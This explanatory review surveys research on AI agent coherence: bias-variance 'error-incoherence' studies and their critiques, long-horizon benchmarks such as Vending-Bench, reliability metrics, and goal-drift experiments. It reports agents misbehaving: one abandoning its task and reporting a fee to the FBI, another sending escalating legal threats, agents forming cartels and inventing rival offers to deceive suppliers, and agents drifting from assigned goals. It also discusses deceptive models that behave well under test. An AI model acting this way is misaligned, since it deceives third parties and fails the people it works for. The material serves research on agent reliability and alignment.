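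Hägele and colleagues sorted questions into equal groups by how long a model reasoned about them on average or, on SWE-bench, by how many actions it took. The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. The Qwen3 models had nearly the same incoherence at a given length whatever their size, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

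The team also asked the safety questions in an open-ended form, where bias can't be measured because there is no single correct response. They converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured how widely the vectors spread. The spread usually grew with reasoning length. This is weaker evidence, because differently worded refusals can add to the spread without contradicting each other.

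How error-incoherence changed with model size depended on question difficulty. The team grouped 5,700 MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, taking longer reasoning to mean a harder question. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest group, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest group noisy. Larger models made fewer errors of both kinds, but on hard questions their repeated mistakes fell faster than their scattered ones. Google's Gemma 3 family showed the same pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 family didn't.

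The team also trained small models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. However, this set-up could count a repeated mistake as variance. The models always produced their most likely output, so the variance came from their different starting points, which lay around the minimum. A model that always stopped short would end up on different sides of the minimum, and its misses would largely cancel in the average.

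All this research dates from the summer of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several generations of stronger models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the measurement on them. The nearest evidence on agents is *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which analysed repeated runs by 11 families of frontier models. Successful runs at a task tended to use the same tools in similar ways, while failing runs gradually drifted away from that pattern. How closely a model kept to the pattern varied most on tasks it sometimes solved, and less on tasks it always failed. Repeated and scattered failures are thus both common, but the study doesn't report each one's share of the error.

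### Whether the size trend comes from the formula

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the data on model size and concluded that the formula alone could produce the trend. When each sample is a single letter, the score for one question comes out at approximately

$$\frac{1-\hat p_m}{1-\hat p_g}$$

where $\hat p_g$ is the share of samples with the correct answer and $\hat p_m$ is the share with the model's most common answer. If the most common answer is correct, the two are equal and the score is 1, however rarely the model slips.

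Graham and colleagues invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them for incoherence with the original team's code. A set with eight right answers and one wrong answer scored 1.000, while a set with the same wrong answer eight times and one right answer scored 0.125. A set with each option chosen three times, as if by guessing, scored 0.940, so the formula rates near-perfect answers as less coherent than guesses.

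Over a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. Questions that a weak model always gets wrong increase the denominator but not the numerator. When a stronger model learns to answer them, the denominator shrinks and the score rises, even if the stronger model changes its answers less often.

The other decompositions in the original paper have the same problem. Under the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities, if a model sometimes gives the right answer and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy, as it does on a single SWE-bench test.

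Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same answers: the entropy of the answers (how evenly they spread over the options), how often two samples disagree, how often a sample differs from the model's usual answer, and how often a model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell between the smallest and largest model in each of the three families. They also fell on GPQA. The original result still stands, in that scatter makes up a larger share of the error of large models on hard questions. But it gives no reason to think that larger models change their answers more often, and in these data they change them less often.

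The finding on length is less vulnerable to this criticism. Models are less accurate on questions they reason about for longer, so a score that tends to rise with accuracy should, other things being equal, fall on those questions, but it rose.

The fall on easy questions is also the opposite of what the formula tends to produce. Wrong answer keys might explain part of it. Hägele and colleagues assume that every answer key is correct. Where one isn't, a strong model will give the right answer each time, and the scoring will count it as an error due to bias. Such errors would make up the largest share of the total in the easy group, where a strong model makes few others.

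### The dispute over what the results mean

Critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* objected first to the name of its measure, "incoherence". In ordinary speech an incoherent agent is muddled or works against itself, but the measure gives a perfect score to a broken model that outputs the same answer to every question. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, agreed about the broken model, and the team conceded that the word had caused confusion. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", though the abstract in the conference listing still uses "incoherence".

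The new name doesn't settle whether bias in these experiments has much to do with misalignment. A small model that always picks the same wrong answer in chemistry has high bias, but it probably just doesn't know any chemistry. Critics distinguished lacking an ability from being inclined to do the wrong thing, and Sohl-Dickstein replied that a lack of ability could itself cause an observed tendency. That is true, but it doesn't help predict whether a capable model would pursue a bad goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful gap between the training objective and the intended one. If so, most of the bias they measured probably came from missing knowledge or skill.

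Critics also questioned whether a high score is reassuring, since a very capable model could have almost no error, nearly all of it variance, and still be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would differ between copies and change over time. The measure supports only the claim about differences between copies, because it compares the results of separate runs and doesn't test whether a goal lasts within a run.

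He also argued that a deceptive model, one that hides a goal of its own, would show bias because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That holds only if the test gives the model a reason to act on its goal. A model that behaved well whenever it was tested would not show this bias.

Hägele and colleagues have since toned down their blog post, which now calls the results evidence that failures may look more like accidents than like the pursuit of goals the model was not trained to have. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, for instance by rewarding the wrong thing. They expect such mistakes to account for most of the error in very capable models, so they want more research on them.

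A more technical objection is that models reason longer about hard questions, so the rise in error-incoherence may be due to difficulty rather than length. The paper partly answers this by splitting a model's samples for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and splitting SWE-bench runs in the same way by number of actions. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence. Since both halves faced the same questions and had about the same accuracy, neither difficulty nor the formula's link with accuracy can explain the gap.

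However, the comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning causes scattered errors. One critic suggested that a long argument can plausibly support more of the options than a short one, so the pattern could come from the questions instead of the models. A model may also reason for longer because it is already wavering between answers. Deliberately changing the amount of reasoning is a better test of cause. When the team raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning on a particular run is therefore a sign that the answer may be unstable, but telling a model to think less would probably not make its errors more consistent.

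Averaging several answers had a larger effect. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for an agent that has already filed Mei's return. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the method is impractical for actions that can't be undone.

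A further criticism is that one number combines failures with different causes and remedies. Mei's agent might forget, after fifty messages, that she wants the larger saving. It might never check whether her items belong to the same order, although one tool call would settle it. Or it might have all the facts in view and still choose badly. The critic who distinguished these causes proposed repeating the missing fact just before the decision, then giving the agent a way to ask for information, and seeing which failures remained. He expected forgetting to account for most of the incoherence on long runs. Nobody seems to have run the test. The three causes also don't correspond to bias and variance, because an agent that forgets the same fact on every run makes a consistent mistake.

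### Three meanings of coherence

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "coherence" for three different properties.

One is agreement across samples, meaning that a model gives compatible answers each time it is asked the same question. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts agree in success or failure. Error-incoherence measures only part of this agreement because it leaves out how often the model errs, as the example of models A and B shows.

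Graham and colleagues measure agreement more directly. They wrote 175 questions that are either high-stakes or have clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and had an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sort the answers into incompatible positions. The score is the entropy $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of answers that take position $k$. It is 0 when all 20 answers agree and about 0.20 when one differs. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.06.

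By this measure, frontier models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. This result is consistent with the finding on length, because the models used no tools and the newest ones ran with reasoning switched off. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the questions also favour these models, since the clear-cut answers tend to be ones that developers train models to give.

The same test gave a very different result for models that researchers had trained to misbehave. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code scored 0.89, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Bad behaviour can therefore be scattered, which fits the "hot mess" idea. But the model also lost 16 points on a school mathematics test, so some of the scatter may come from damage to its general ability.

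Coherence can also mean consistent preferences, where a model's choices fit together as if it valued some outcomes more than others. Graham and colleagues review conflicting evidence on this. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave models thousands of choices between two options and fitted a numerical value to each option, allowing for some random noise. These values explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. But *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found that a model that prefers A to B often fails to prefer an improved version of A to B. Forcing a choice may also create some apparent preferences. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) added a neutral option to such comparisons, GPT-4o picked it every time.

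Error-incoherence doesn't measure whether an agent's preferences are coherent, because it compares repeated answers to one question with a correct answer. A test of preferences has to compare answers to different questions, and it needs no correct answer.

The last meaning of coherence is pursuing one goal throughout a run. This meaning matters most for the fear that an AI might pursue its own ends. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the loss of a goal as a separate problem from falling accuracy.

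Sohl-Dickstein's original argument was partly about this kind of coherence. In a 2023 survey that Hägele and colleagues reproduce, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But the second group had to judge both how well a single fixed goal explained each entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. These can differ, since a large company may pursue many goals without undermining any of them. The survey and the experiments therefore measured different things, so agreement between them adds little support.

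Error-incoherence is calculated only from how each run ends, so it can't show whether an agent keeps to one goal during a run. Suppose the shop's agent spends one whole conversation trying to avoid paying Mei a refund and the next trying to end the chat as quickly as possible. The agent would score as incoherent because the results would differ, even though it pursued a single wrong goal throughout each conversation. An agent that lost track of Mei's request halfway through every conversation, but always ended by filing the same wrong return, would score as perfectly coherent.

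## Decline and breakdown over long tasks

Researchers can test whether an agent keeps to its goal only if the run is long enough for the agent to lose track of it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) was the first benchmark with long-term coherence in its title. It came from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses. The benchmark gave agents a long job made of easy parts, so that failures would come from the job's length rather than its difficulty.

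### A simulated vending machine

The agent starts with $500, runs a vending machine with twelve slots and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers through web search, orders stock by email and sets prices. A second agent plays the human worker who fills the machine and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines how many customers buy at a given price. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of its history, but can keep notes in three kinds of database. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth (cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices).

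Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini averaged $907. The one person who tried the task reached $844 after five hours. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in only three runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well once and failed within days the other four times. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that some of this variation comes from the simulation, because the wholesalers' replies also differ from run to run.

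Most of the breakdowns began when an agent misread the expected delivery date in a wholesaler's confirmation email. It assumed the order had arrived by that morning, although the goods could come later in the day, then sent its worker to fill the machine and got an error because the stock wasn't there. Waiting for the delivery email would have solved the problem, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to go on. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent increasingly severe legal threats to a wholesaler who had delivered the goods, and ended by giving him one second to pay. Recoveries were rare, but Gemini 2.0 Flash resumed selling after hundreds of idle messages, when it noticed the date on an old email.

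Backlund and Petersson argue that long inputs filling the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, can't be the only cause of breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 on average, 51 days after its 30,000-token memory had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. But it rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, before its memory filled on day 111. Even the higher correlation doesn't show that full memory caused the breakdowns, since an agent that sends fewer messages per simulated day will reach both points later.

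Backlund and Petersson provide better evidence by testing the effect of memory size directly. They ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. This is also evidence against forgetting as the main cause of the decline, because the agent with the smallest memory lost the most history. However, they tested only one weak model, with five runs per setting, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current models.

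### Whether profit measures coherence

Andon Labs has since made the job harder. The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, far more than any model has earned, but that figure does not come from people playing.

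Petersson (2026) said in a talk that Claude Opus 4.8 scored much worse on Vending-Bench than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which led the ranking. His team first suspected a fault in the benchmark, but he now attributes the drop to Anthropic's decision to leave out a part of training meant to develop business skills. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, a score intended to measure coherence fell because the model had learned less about business.

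Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes weaknesses in bargaining and pricing, as well as behavior that looks more like a failure of coherence. Opus 4.8 paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did. In a version with competing machines, it priced Coke well above its rivals and didn't lower the price even when sales stopped. The apparent coherence failure was in its notes. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated overlapping files with names like "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". The final balance combines the effects of both kinds of weakness. The same was true in 2025, when GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human player but earned less because it set its prices too low.

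Dishonesty can raise profits too. Petersson reports that agents formed cartels and invented rival offers to bargain down a supplier's price. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 behaved deceptively and that Opus 4.8 was an improvement. Some of Opus 4.8's lost profit may therefore come from behaving better.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to separate these influences. One agent runs 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Orders take three days to arrive, each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, and customer demand is modelled on sales records from real machines. For comparison, a conventional program runs the same business using standard stock-control formulas. Each model ran three times in the same simulated world, so differences between its runs come from its own decisions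 and random variation in the resulting sales.

The program finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three runs and averaged 309,000, while GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. All 15 runs made money, so none collapsed as the worst runs did in 2025. An agent can be consistent between runs and still be mediocre at business. The standard deviation between runs was about 11% of the average for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, although GPT-6.1 Sol ended with three times as much money.

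Shi and colleagues also score individual skills. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, but its machines stood empty about a quarter of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol did worst on pricing but earned the most, probably because it kept its shelves full.

Changes within a run are better evidence about coherence than the final balance. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Shi and colleagues caution that the weather, holidays and stock levels also changed, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents got worse. Some individual runs provide clearer evidence. GLM-5.3-Flash planned four deliveries that needed more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and planned the same four deliveries again five days later. Kimi K3 ordered an identical bundle of 21 products six times in about five weeks, though the warehouse already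 held 2,158 unsold units of one of them. The agents needed little business skill to avoid these mistakes, because they already had the necessary information. But Shi and colleagues picked the examples by reading trajectories and don't know how common such lapses are.

Other tests of long-term coherence also measure performance in money. *MerchantBench* (2026) simulates a year of running an online store. The best agent ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average assets, but that gap, too, reflects both coherence and commercial skill.

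### Whether success falls faster than chance predicts

Another approach is to give agents separate tasks of different lengths and see how their success changes with length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would take to do them: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 minutes (medium), 30 minutes to 2 hours (long) and over 2 hours (very long). One short software task is to fix a single indexing error, and one long task is to add secure logins to a web application. Each combination of length and subject has 33 tasks. They tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, three times per task in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

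They define their first metric, the reliability decay curve, as pass^k at each task length, but in the results they plot the ordinary success rate. It averaged 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long. Each model's success rates all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 99, although three runs per task should sometimes produce thirds of a task. The rates therefore appear to count one outcome per task. A curve built this way shows that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but not whether their results also vary more from run to run.

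Khanal and colleagues compare the decline with a simple baseline. If each step fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and a single failed step ruins the task, an agent completes a task of $T$ steps with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong would complete about 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Doubling the number of steps squares the success rate.

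They conclude that real agents decline faster than this. They treat long tasks as having four times as many steps as short ones, so they predict that Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, would succeed on $0.758^4$, or 33%, of long ones. The actual figure was 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, had a predicted success rate of 30% and an actual rate of 62.6%. Six of the ten did worse than predicted on medium tasks, which gives some support for a steep early drop. After that the decline levels off, and six models did better on very long tasks than on long ones.

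For a given error rate per step, clustered errors should make success on long tasks more common, not rarer as Khanal and colleagues argue. They propose that errors cluster because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, but all of its errors fall in runs where it gets every step wrong. It would complete 99% of tasks, however long they were. For success to fall faster than the baseline, the risk of a first error has to grow as the run goes on. That could happen as an agent's history gets longer, but showing it would require measuring the rate of first errors at each step.

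The baseline also undermines one of their recommendations. They suggest splitting very long tasks into short ones, and expect this to raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But the whole task succeeds only if every part does. With four parts, the chance of that is $0.929^4$, or about 74%, which is lower than for the undivided task. Splitting helps only if someone can check each part and rerun the ones that failed.

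### Partial credit and the meaning of length

An agent that finishes most of a two-hour job has done more than one that gave up at the start, although both count as failures. The graceful degradation score gives partial credit:

$$\text{GDS}=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the agent completes subtask $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. In a task about a slow database, the weights are 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for writing a fix that reduces the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests.

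The score is useful if a person can take over half-finished work, but less useful to Mei if the agent finds her order, compares the prices and gets her consent but never files the return. It also mostly follows the success rate, averaging only 5 to 10 points higher at each length.

Its most informative result is that the decline depended on the type of work. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones. It fell from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. This is probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. METR's time horizon also relies on human time. Plotting scores against the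 number of steps would test more directly whether long runs cause failure.

Even that would not separate length from difficulty, because adding secure logins is both a longer and a harder task than fixing an indexing error. Vending-Bench separates them better, since stocking the machine is no harder on day 100 than on day 10.

Some of the decline may also come from limits that Khanal and colleagues set. They expected very long tasks to take about 60 steps, but the paper gives the step limit as 50 in one passage and 70 in another. A run could also end because the agent had used 120,000 input tokens. If that limit covers everything sent to the model over the whole run, it could take effect much sooner, because each step resends the growing history. The researchers cut tool results off at 4,000 characters, or about 1,000 tokens. An agent whose results always reached that length would hit the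 token limit at about step 15.

The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign of clustered errors, but they don't report how many runs hit a limit. An agent that ran out of tokens while still reading its files would produce the same result, and so would a harder first subtask.

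### Variance amplification

The variance amplification factor (VAF) is meant to show whether an agent becomes less predictable on longer tasks. It divides the variance of success rates across the longer tasks by the variance across the shorter ones. The VAF was 2.37 to 2.60 for the four strongest models and 0.26 to 1.26 for the other six, although Khanal and colleagues had expected it to be well above 1 for every model. They conclude that a high VAF is a sign of capability.

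The formula largely guarantees this result. With $p$ as the average success rate, each variance is about $p(1-p)$, so the factor should be close to

$$\frac{p_{\text{longer}}(1-p_{\text{longer}})}{p_{\text{shorter}}(1-p_{\text{shorter}})}$$

The table compares the published values with values calculated from the success rates alone.

| Model | Success, short and medium | Success, long and very long | Published VAF | VAF from success rates |
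|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
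| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The match is imperfect, especially for the weakest models, but the same four models rank highest and the other six keep their order. The variance, $p(1-p)$, is highest when an agent succeeds half the time, so it rises when a strong model falls from 94% to 82% and drops when a weak model falls from 18% to 5%.

Khanal and colleagues recognise that a model that nearly always fails has little variance to amplify. Yet they advise choosing models with both a high success rate on long tasks and a high VAF. By that advice, a model whose success rate falls from 99% to 82% on longer tasks, giving a VAF of about 15, would look better on VAF than a model that stays at 99% and has a VAF of 1.

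The factor is based on variance between tasks, not between repeated runs of one task, so it also doesn't measure what a user would call unpredictability. A steady agent and an erratic one with the same average success rates would get the same factor.

### Detecting a meltdown

The meltdown onset point is meant to mark the step at which an agent stops making sense. It is the first step where the entropy of the tools used in the agent's last five calls exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. Five calls to three different tools give at most 1.52 bits, and five calls to four different tools give 1.92. An agent therefore exceeds the threshold exactly when it uses at least four different tools in five calls.

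A lot of ordinary work would set off the detector. Mei's agent could do it by opening her order, looking up prices, checking the policy and filing the return in quick succession. An agent stuck on one tool has an entropy of zero and never sets it off, although Khanal and colleagues include looping over the same calls in their definition of a meltdown. They also stopped runs in which an agent made an identical call three times within six steps, so the detector never ran on the worst loops in full. It would also have missed some of the most obvious breakdowns in Vending-Bench. The o3-mini agent that only described its tool calls made none to count, and an agent that sends one furious email after another is using a single tool.

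DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates on very long tasks, at 19% and 13%, and also the highest partial-credit scores. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. But the behavior they describe includes calling the same tool repeatedly with slightly different inputs, which would lower the entropy. A simpler explanation is that these two models use a wider mix of tools. People would have to read the flagged runs to check, which Khanal and colleagues have left for later. Until then, the day sales stop in Vending-Bench is a cruder but more convincing sign of breakdown, because it records a loss of progress whether the agent is looping or has gone silent.

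### Whether notes help

Khanal and colleagues found that letting agents take notes did not improve any model's partial-credit score on the long and very long tasks. They tested this with their second scaffold, which gives the agent a tool for saving notes and adds all of the notes to the prompt at every step. Notes should have helped if the agents were failing because they lost track of earlier facts. They count six models as worse off and four as unaffected, but the division is unclear, since they treat a drop of 0.03 as harm for GLM-4.5 Air and as neutral for DeepSeek V3. The largest drops were from 0.85 to 0.71 for Kimi K2.5 and from 0.71 to 0.58 for Mistral Small 3.2.

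The test put note-taking at a disadvantage. Saving a note used one of a limited number of steps, and resending the notes used tokens. The agents could also still see their conversation history, so many notes probably repeated it. *YC-Bench* (2026), in which an agent runs a simulated start-up for a year, creates a need for notes by showing the agent only its last 20 turns. An agent that doesn't write down which clients are out to cheat it will repeat an expensive mistake once the first encounter is no longer shown.

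Agents don't always use the notes they keep. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of almost every day's trading and never looked one up. It still earned more than any other model, and Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may have helped it reason.

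## Drift from the original goal or behaviour

An agent can also stay active and orderly throughout a run but end up working towards the wrong thing. Researchers call this drift, and measure it against either the goal the developer assigned or the agent's own earlier behaviour. The two measures can disagree. If Mei's shop changes its policy to allow both a return and an exchange on the same order, a good agent will start filing both, so its behaviour will change while its goal stays the same. An agent that overlooks the new policy will look stable compared with its earlier behaviour, even though it is no longer doing what the shop wants.

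### Pressure to abandon a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents as portfolio managers at a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt, an instruction given before the conversation starts, tells the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, which represents one quarter, the agent gets a budget, some news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and can look up each company's emissions. No stock serves both goals. In one quarter, for example, analysts forecast growth of 8% to 11% for the oil and chemical companies and under 2% for the clean-energy ones. The researchers can therefore tell which goal the agent is pursuing from its trades, without relying on an LLM judge or the agent's own account.

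The agent faced pressure from news of rivals' success, complaints from investors and distracting technical questions from colleagues. Once it began buying the wrong stocks, it also received articles praising the change. None of the messages contained an order to change its goal. Appeals to helpfulness, such as an email about what pension funds needed, worked better than blunt demands.

The score for drift through actions is

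$$GD_{\text{actions}}=\max\big(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}}-\phi_{\text{test}}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal. An agent that invests 80% this way in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Uninvested money counts against the agent too, because the simulation keeps reminding it to invest.

Each of four models was run 20 times, with 30 quarters per run. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two strongest models, drifted most in the profit version, with scores above 0.9. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that it had only one goal and should completely ignore the alternative, significantly reduced drift in every case.

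The scores for the simple prompt don't isolate the effect of pressure, because every baseline run used the stronger prompt. An agent with the simple prompt might buy some clean-energy stocks even if nobody complained. It would then score as having drifted, even though its behaviour hadn't changed since the first quarter.

### Returning to a goal after a detour

Another version of the test gives the agent a temporary goal. Its real goal is low emissions, but it must first maximise profits until the fund reaches $5 billion, then switch at once and sell its high-emission stocks. The agent isn't told when the fund reaches that size, so it has to keep checking with a tool. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters. The 64-quarter phase used about 91,000 tokens on average, and the ten quarters that followed brought some conversations to well over 100,000.

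Here an agent can also drift by doing nothing, so there is a second score:

$$GD_{\text{inaction}}=\max\big(0,\ \psi_{\text{test}}-\psi_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

where $\psi$ is the share of the final portfolio that is still in high-emission stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for actions in all 240 of its runs and showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters, or about 15,000 tokens. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku spent its new money correctly but, after longer profit phases, left more of its old stocks unsold.

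Part of this rise with length is arithmetic. Suppose budgets are equal, prices are flat, and an agent puts every new dollar into clean-energy stocks once the profit phase ends but never sells anything. After a 2-quarter profit phase and 10 quarters of clean investment, 2/12 of its portfolio is in high-emission stocks, which gives a score of about 0.17. After a 64-quarter profit phase, the same behaviour gives a share of 64/74 and a score of about 0.86, roughly five times higher.

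Agents fail to sell in the first place because of something in their conversation history, not because of arithmetic. When Arike and colleagues erased the conversation at the end of the profit phase but left the portfolio intact, drift no longer rose significantly with the length of the phase, so the agents could handle a large portfolio. It is unclear how much this depends on the particular history, because the researchers generated only one profit phase per model and started all 20 runs from it.

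Forgetting doesn't seem to fully explain the drift. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal, and the answers mostly matched the trades. One Haiku agent correctly described both phases, including the instruction to switch to low emissions, but then concluded that it was now selecting stocks purely for growth. After stating its goal, a GPT-4o agent instead reviewed its portfolio and named two heavy polluters that it should sell.

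### Copying earlier behaviour

To find out what in the history caused drift, Arike and colleagues first tested whether distance from the system prompt alone was enough. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than with the real history, except for Haiku's failure to sell.

They then kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent had written or done, along with the tools' replies, with random strings. The agents drifted more when the history contained more of these strings. This suggests that the agents were pattern-matching, continuing the kind of output already in their history. Pattern-matching would also explain why a strong prompt worked well under pressure alone but less well after a detour. Under pressure alone, the agent could repeat its first good decision every quarter, whereas after a detour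 it had to depart from dozens of earlier decisions.

The paper concludes that pattern-matching is the primary mechanism, but its evidence is weaker than that conclusion requires. If so, the agents that drifted with random strings should be the ones that drifted with real histories. The researchers tested this with correlations across five phase lengths. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.878 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only one of their six does. Two scores that both rise with length would also tend to correlate even if they had different causes. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers call this result only suggestive.

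The result with the random strings is evidence that agents copy the form of their past outputs, but an agent can do that without adopting a new goal. An agent that copied the strings would make no valid trades, and the score would count that as maximum drift.

GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history of the profit phase than when it continued from its own. Sonnet bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's history. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, and a large gap between the two models remained whichever history they had.

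### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, made such swaps the main test and used newer models. They compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one with extended reasoning ("thinking") and one without. Their score looks at the agent's position each quarter:

$$GD_t=\frac12-\frac12\left(\frac{\text{right stocks}_t-\text{wrong stocks}_t}{\text{total budget}_t}\right)$$

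For a fully invested portfolio, this measure is the share held in the wrong stocks. Unlike a running total, it returns to zero if the agent corrects itself.

When the goal was profit and investors pressed for lower emissions, only GPT-4o mini drifted. The other models' drift stayed at or near zero for all 30 quarters. Menon and colleagues then took a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each of the other models continue it for ten more quarters, repeating this ten times per model. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini generally drifted further than GPT-4o mini had. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

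Results also varied between runs for most models, so small differences in the messages seem to have affected whether a model recovered. Since every run continued from the same GPT-4o mini history, the experiment can't show how often a typical history would have this effect.

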